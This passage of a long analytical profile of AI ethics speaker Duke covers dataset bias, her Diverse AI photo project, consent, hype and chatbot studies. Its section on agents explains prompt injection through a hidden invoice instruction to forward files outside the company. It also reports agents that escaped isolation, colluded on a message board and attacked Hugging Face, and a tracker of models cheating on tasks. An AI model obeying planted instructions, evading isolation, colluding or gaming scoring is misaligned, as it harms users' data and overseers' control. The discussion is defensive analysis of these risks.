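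That argument fits Google Photos, but Amazon's tool put women at a disadvantage, and women are not a niche group. The Rite Aid ban shows that biased software can also be costly. The commercial argument is strongest where the people affected aren't customers and have no practical way to complain, as with the communities Duke wants to photograph.

She also blamed weak regulation, saying that only parts of the EU's AI Act were in force and that it kept changing. Her criticism was fair in early 2026, although the Act addresses her main concern. Its rules for high-risk systems, which didn't yet apply, require training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

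Duke also said that researchers still don't know how to fix bias in generative AI, and gave Google's Gemini as the example. Its developers had tried to make its pictures more diverse, and it produced a black man when users asked about the first pope. This complicates her other reasons, because Google had evidently spent money on the problem but lacked a method for determining when diversity fitted the request.

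### Synthetic data

The Click Here host asked for a solution that wouldn't require rebuilding every data set. Duke suggested synthetic data, where a developer uses a sample of real photographs to generate more pictures of people from different cultures. She said this would save some of the cost of photography, but that it was still expensive and few people used it. She put more weight on rigorous data ethics processes, which she wanted start-ups as well as large companies to adopt.

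She was right not to rely on synthetic data. A generator that draws white men by default will fill a data set with them unless someone corrects it, and asking it for other cultures can produce stereotypes. *SCoFT* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion often represented some nations with dirty buildings. The researchers reduced such stereotypes by training the model further, but they first had to work with communities to collect real, culturally representative images.

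### Diverse AI

Duke wants her own organisation, Diverse AI, to gather them. She and Steph Wright, head of the Scottish AI Alliance, had led the UK and Scottish branches of Women in AI but left to work on more than gender. They launched Diverse AI in London and Edinburgh in June 2023. By early 2024 it had over 250 members and relied on volunteers and donations, according to BusinessCloud.

Most of Diverse AI's visible work has been education and events. Its *Events* page lists webinars, an introductory AI workshop at Salesforce's London office and summer mixers up to 2025, with companies such as EY and Dentsu as sponsors. Duke also promoted the organisation's work in Belfast on 21 February 2024, when the Foundation for Science and Technology interviewed her before an audience at the NI Science Festival. Ulster University, which hosted the event, described education, research and events as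 the organisation's three main activities.

Diverse AI's research began with a project to build a benchmark for language models and a data set of marginalised voices. Its newer plan is to collect five million images. It would pay photographers in countries of the Global South to visit remote areas and photograph people, their surroundings, and events such as weddings and funerals. It would put the pictures online for anyone to use.

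The plan is less advanced than the publicity suggests. JLA, one of Duke's speaker agencies, says she "is also building" the data set, but Duke said in 2026 that the project needed capital "that we do not even have". Even the $1 million that was too much for Google would provide only 20 cents per image for the photographer's fee, travel, labelling and storage. Five million images looks very ambitious for a volunteer organisation, and a pilot in a few communities would be easier to fund.

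JLA also says the data set will contain "the images and cultures of 2.6 billion people" who lack internet access. That figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which lowered its estimate to 2.2 billion in November 2025. The description can't be literally true with either figure, because five million pictures would be one for every 440 to 520 people.

### "No one has done it"

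Duke told AI Made Simple that "no one has done it" and that people she spoke to said nobody had even thought of it. But the Gapminder Foundation's Dollar Street collection has photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, labelled with location and household income. Some of those homes have no internet access. Harvard SEAS's *Neural network trained using diverse dataset outperforms conventionally trained* (2023) reports that a model trained on these pictures correctly identified household items 65% more often than models trained on less diverse sets from the web.

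A team at Michigan also used Dollar Street to test for bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that developers use to screen training data. University of Michigan Engineering's *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives* (2023) warns that this screening could discard pictures from poorer households as if they were mislabelled. If so, part of Duke's data set could be removed before any model learned from it, unless developers also changed their filters.

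Others have worked on the same gap. In 2018, Google itself announced a more globally diverse branch of its Open Images collection, described in Batra and Barnes's *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended*. *GeoDE*, by Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, presents 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. They collected these images because pictures scraped from the web come mostly from Europe and North America.

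The closest precedent for Duke's plan to photograph people is Sony AI's FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia. It is much smaller than what Duke plans, but developers can use it to test existing models for bias, which takes far fewer images than training.

Duke's proposal is still new in some respects. None of these collections concentrates on the ceremonies and daily life of offline communities, or comes near five million pictures of them. Her idea of paying local photographers is also good. *Flickr Africa*, a study of geotagged photographs, found that non-local photographers took a substantial number of the images from Africa. But a photographer from the capital may be nearly as much of an outsider in a remote village as a tourist.

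### Whose permission counts

Duke acknowledged that IBM had tried to collect more varied faces. In 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs meant to make facial recognition fairer, but later withdrew it. Duke attributed the withdrawal to copyright, saying that IBM had scraped images it had no licence to use.

The main problem was that the people in the pictures had never agreed to let IBM measure their faces. Photographers had published the pictures on Flickr under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse, but those licences covered only the copyright in the pictures. Some of the people pictured sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data.

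Duke's plan could repeat the mistake, because paying photographers secures only the rights to the pictures. She didn't say on the podcast how Diverse AI would ask for consent from the people being photographed, some of them at a funeral. Sony AI did get informed consent for FHIBE, and its researchers called the data set challenging and expensive to make, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

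Consent would be even harder to get in the places Duke has in mind. Someone who has never been online would need a careful explanation of what an open data set is and who might download it, including companies that build facial recognition. They would also need a way to withdraw consent offline. Diverse AI could delete a picture from its own site, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

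## Warnings about hype, AI agents and reliance on chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Bias has remained Duke's main subject, but since 2024 she has also warned that companies adopt AI because of hype, and that people who rely on chatbots stop thinking for themselves. She thinks companies give too much freedom to AI agents, which are systems that use tools or accounts to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision.

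### Conundrum, paradox, dilemma

Duke gave a talk called "The AI Conundrum: Navigating AI's Complexities with a Responsible AI Framework" at least three times in 2024. SpeakerHub lists it at the recruitment company StepStone and the law firm Dentons in London in March, and at the Moldova Digital Summit in June. In September she spoke at Oslo Innovation Week on "The AI Paradox", about building trust in AI. Only the titles of these talks survive, and they show little more than that she was still offering the framework as an answer.

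Hype became a theme in the same period. In her abstract for another talk, she describes a "gold rush" in AI, with hype increasing daily. In December 2024 she appeared on Al Jazeera's business programme *Counting the Cost*, in an episode with a title about whether AI would drive explosive economic growth or was "just hype". She could still be upbeat with some audiences, as in "The AI Prospect", her talk to web developers in Portland, Oregon, in May 2024.

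Duke's keynote "The AI Dilemma" is better documented. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary by the software company Acquia, reports her argument that AI is only as smart as its data, so a model that learns from people's unconscious biases will leave some people out. Acquia shows the video with others from its 2024 London conference, so she almost certainly gave the talk there first. The title was new, but she had been making the argument since 2021.

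She gave a talk with the same title in Dubai on 18 February 2025, according to SpeakerHub. The schedule in Platinumlist's *SIFAMO AI Summit 2025* instead lists an hour-long talk by her called "The Power of AI Unveiled". The summit was promoting automation tools to businesses, which may explain the more positive title.

Two weeks earlier, Duke joined a panel at the Digital Almaty forum in Kazakhstan, where she spoke about "AI and Humans: Threat or Benefit". Astana Hub quotes her as saying that AI could help with hunger, healthcare, crisis response and disability, but that society had not yet fully realised these benefits. She also cited the risks of inequality, privacy breaches, biased algorithms and threats to national security.

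Kazakhstan's Ministry of Internal Affairs said citizens lost 45 billion tenge (about $86 million) to online fraud in 2024. Its vice minister, Saken Sarsenov, warned the forum about cybercrime and deepfakes and suggested ending anonymity on the internet. The Astana Times' *Digital Almaty 2025 Explores AI Transformations, Business Growth* introduces Duke's remarks with "Sharing the sentiment". Nothing in her quoted remarks supports his proposal, and a government that could identify everyone online would create the kind of privacy risk she had just listed. The ministry also said that 98% of the victims had handed over their data voluntarily, a problem that better education could reduce without ending anonymity.

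### Responsible AI as strategy

Duke first discussed agents and cognition at length on AI Made Simple. The episode is undated, but she most likely recorded it in February or March 2026. She can't have recorded it before the last days of January, when OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and files, took that name. She called OpenClaw "very recent" and also discussed Moltbook, a social network for agents that launched the same week.

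Duke told executives that responsible AI should be "part and parcel" of how a company adopts AI. She advised them to learn about the technology, work out where it would help, and then measure what they spent, what they got back and how employees felt about it. She also said customers should know when they are dealing with a machine. She was pleased to hear of employees resisting orders to use AI, because she thought companies waste money when they pay for tools nobody wants.

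This is good advice for a company that treats responsible AI as a form to fill in after the product is finished. But Duke didn't discuss a risk of merging it into strategy, which is that the manager who answers for the product's revenue may also end up deciding whether it is safe to release. Her 2023 framework dealt with this under responsibility, but SAFE-HAI, the version the host recommended to listeners, has no such heading. A company could build the checks into ordinary work and still give someone outside the product team the power to stop a launch.

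Speakers Associates, one of her agencies, now opens her biography with a similar point, that most organisations have an AI policy but very few have the mechanisms to put it into practice.

Duke also contrasted laptops, which must meet certain standards before manufacturers can sell them, with AI software, which she said had no regulation or standards at all. That is too strong, since she had already told the host that parts of the EU's AI Act were in force, and the international standards body ISO published a standard for managing AI in 2023. Her complaint is fairer if she meant that a company can put a general-purpose chatbot into an office program without first proving its answers are reliable.

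### Hype, jobs and Klarna

Duke's example of hype was Moltbook, which claimed to have 1.5 million agents. She said that 500,000 of them were fake and that humans had "manufactured everything". Her first claim is close to the truth. A security researcher showed that one agent could open 500,000 accounts, and his company, Wiz, reported that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents each. But AI models did write many of the posts, even if people had set up the models and told them what to write about.

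She was less consistent about jobs. She dismissed forecasts of mass displacement as "hype and propaganda" from "tech bros", and said it hadn't happened on the scale they predicted. Later in the episode she said companies had been getting rid of employees because AI was cheaper, and that musicians and artists were losing their livelihoods. Both claims can be true if the losses are real but smaller than forecast, but she gave no figures for either.

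Her main evidence was a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company that replaced staff with AI, regretted it and hired people back. The automatic transcript gives the name as "Planar", but she clearly meant Klarna. In February 2024 Klarna said that its new AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

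Duke was right that Klarna changed course, but she overstated how far. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Duke also described layoffs, but Klarna had reduced its workforce mostly by not replacing people who left. She concluded that AI "cannot replace" Klarna's customer service and that companies that try could go bankrupt. The better lesson is that AI can handle most routine enquiries, but a company still needs enough people for the rest.

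### Why she calls agents half-baked

Duke called agents a "wild beast" and a magnified version of generative AI, which she said was uncontrollable about 70% of the time. As with her 5% figure for bias, she didn't say what she was measuring. More usefully, she wanted companies to log what an agent does and never give one complete autonomy.

One reason was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise its invoices, and one invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The agent may do it, though a clerk would find the request odd. Duke pointed out that the instruction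 can be in white text on a white page, so a person checking the invoice would never see it.

She went too far in saying that agents will execute any such command. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and the better models usually do. But an attacker can keep trying. If an agent obeys only 1% of malicious emails and an attacker sends it 200 different ones, the chance that at least one works is about 87%, assuming each attempt is independent.

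The log Duke recommended would record which pages the agent visited and how it reached its result. In the invoice example, the company could use the log to find out which file contained the instruction and what the agent had sent, but only after the folder had been lost. Preventing the loss requires limits on what the agent can do, such as letting it read invoices but not send email outside the company.

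Duke's rule against "100% autonomy" doesn't settle where those limits should be, since almost any agent has some restriction and would pass. A more useful rule would separate actions a company can undo from those it can't. An agent could draft a reply or sort files without asking, but would need approval to pay a supplier or delete records. Asking for approval too often would defeat the purpose, because an employee who gets 200 requests a day will soon start clicking yes without reading them.

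### Oversight after the 2026 incidents

Events since the episode have strengthened the case for supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

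Duke's warning about autonomy fits this case well, but her explanation of the danger doesn't. She described agents as robots that obey whoever gives the command. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. No outsider had to trick them. A company that protected its agents only against prompt injection would still be exposed to this kind of behaviour.

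The incident also shows that logs aren't enough on their own. Duke was right to insist on them, because investigators need records to work out which of 1,200 agents did what. But no human team could read that many logs as the agents worked. Someone would also need software to flag suspicious actions, a way to stop the agents quickly, and a place to store the logs where the agents couldn't alter them.

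Agents also differ a great deal, which her general warning doesn't capture. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business could avoid much of the risk by choosing its model carefully, but even at the lower rate an agent would cheat about four times in every 500 tasks.

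### Is AI "not there yet"?

Duke ended the episode by calling AI a great technology that is "not there yet". Her judgement of its ability has aged less well than her advice about supervision. She recommended AI for scheduling, meeting notes, research and summaries, but thought it was poor at writing and creative work.

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. If growth had been steady, it would have been about six hours when Duke spoke. A list of mostly office chores therefore already understated what models could do, at least for software, which is most of what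 METR tests.

Finishing half the tasks is far from reliable, though. A manager who gives an agent ten such jobs can expect about five good results and has to find out which five they are. Checking is quick when the answer is easy to test, as it often is with code, but sometimes someone has to repeat the work to know whether it is right.

Duke sometimes argued that agents need supervision because they are unfinished, which implies that better ones would need less. Her case for supervision would be stronger without that premise, because a more capable agent can do more damage before anyone notices. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had to be good at hacking to do it.

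### What she means by safety

Duke has mostly used "safety" to mean whether a model's output could hurt someone. She told European Business Magazine that developers should ask what the output is like, whether it is safe and whether it could lead to further harm. She treated hacking and data leaks separately, as questions of robustness.

That definition works well for a chatbot, which only produces text, but it is harder to apply to an agent, which can write a polite message while deleting the wrong files. The agents in the July incident also do not fit easily under robustness, since nobody was attacking them. To cover agents, a company would have to check what they do as well as what they write.

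When Duke calls AI "uncontrollable", she means that developers can't predict or explain what a model will produce. In debates about AI risk, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer correct or shut down a system. She didn't discuss that possibility on AI Made Simple, and she didn't mention human extinction there or in her European Business Magazine interview.

Verdict, a technology news site that interviewed Duke after she left Google, mentioned existential risk but attributed the warning to unnamed experts. It attributed a different remark to Duke, that companies lag behind researchers in understanding how to use AI responsibly. None of this shows whether she thinks extinction is likely, unlikely or a distraction. Her hosts were mostly interested in business, and she answered their questions.

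### Chatbots and the brain

Duke's newest warning is that relying on AI damages people's thinking. She said an MIT study had found a 45% decline in cognition among heavy ChatGPT users. She almost certainly meant *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues, which did not find such a decline.

The researchers divided 54 people from universities in the Boston area into three groups of 18. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with neither. Each person did this three times over several months while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The researchers estimated how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected. The connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group with no tools.

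Duke's figure probably comes from social media posts that announced a 47% fall in brain connectivity. The posts compared 79 connections in the group without tools with 42 in the ChatGPT group. These were different people doing different tasks, so the gap wasn't a decline in anyone's connectivity. The study also didn't select heavy users or test general cognition before and after. Lower connectivity during a task done with ChatGPT doesn't show weaker cognitive ability.

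A fourth session came closer to answering that question. Eighteen participants returned and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without help. Their brain connections were weaker than those of people who had practised writing unaided. But there were only nine people in this group, and the difference could reflect a lack of practice, since this was their first unaided essay in the study.

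Another result supports Duke better. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This matches Duke's experience. She told the host that when she let a chatbot write for her, she wasn't thinking or using her own voice, and she had sometimes read a sentence three times without understanding it. She has since cut back and says she feels happier.

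She also said that research by OpenAI and MIT had found mental health problems in heavy users. In one trial from that research, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and those who used it longest did worse on all four.

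These findings are reasons for concern, but they don't show that longer chatbot use made people lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared over the same four weeks without one.

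Duke went further when she said that a man killed his mother and himself "because" he believed what ChatGPT told him. His published conversations show the chatbot endorsing his paranoid beliefs, which is alarming. But he already had a history of mental illness, and the conversations can't show that he would have been harmless without the chatbot.

Duke recommended that employers limit how long staff spend using AI. She also said that using it for research and summaries "will not affect your human brain", while writing with it would. Neither study supports that distinction. Both left out summaries, and reading a long report also involves thinking. Asking employees to write a first draft before they open the chatbot may be more useful than limiting their hours. In the MIT study's last session, people who had written their earlier essays unaided and then received ChatGPT remembered their work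 better than those who had started with ChatGPT and then wrote unaided. With nine people in each group, this is weak evidence, but the rule would be easy for a company to try.
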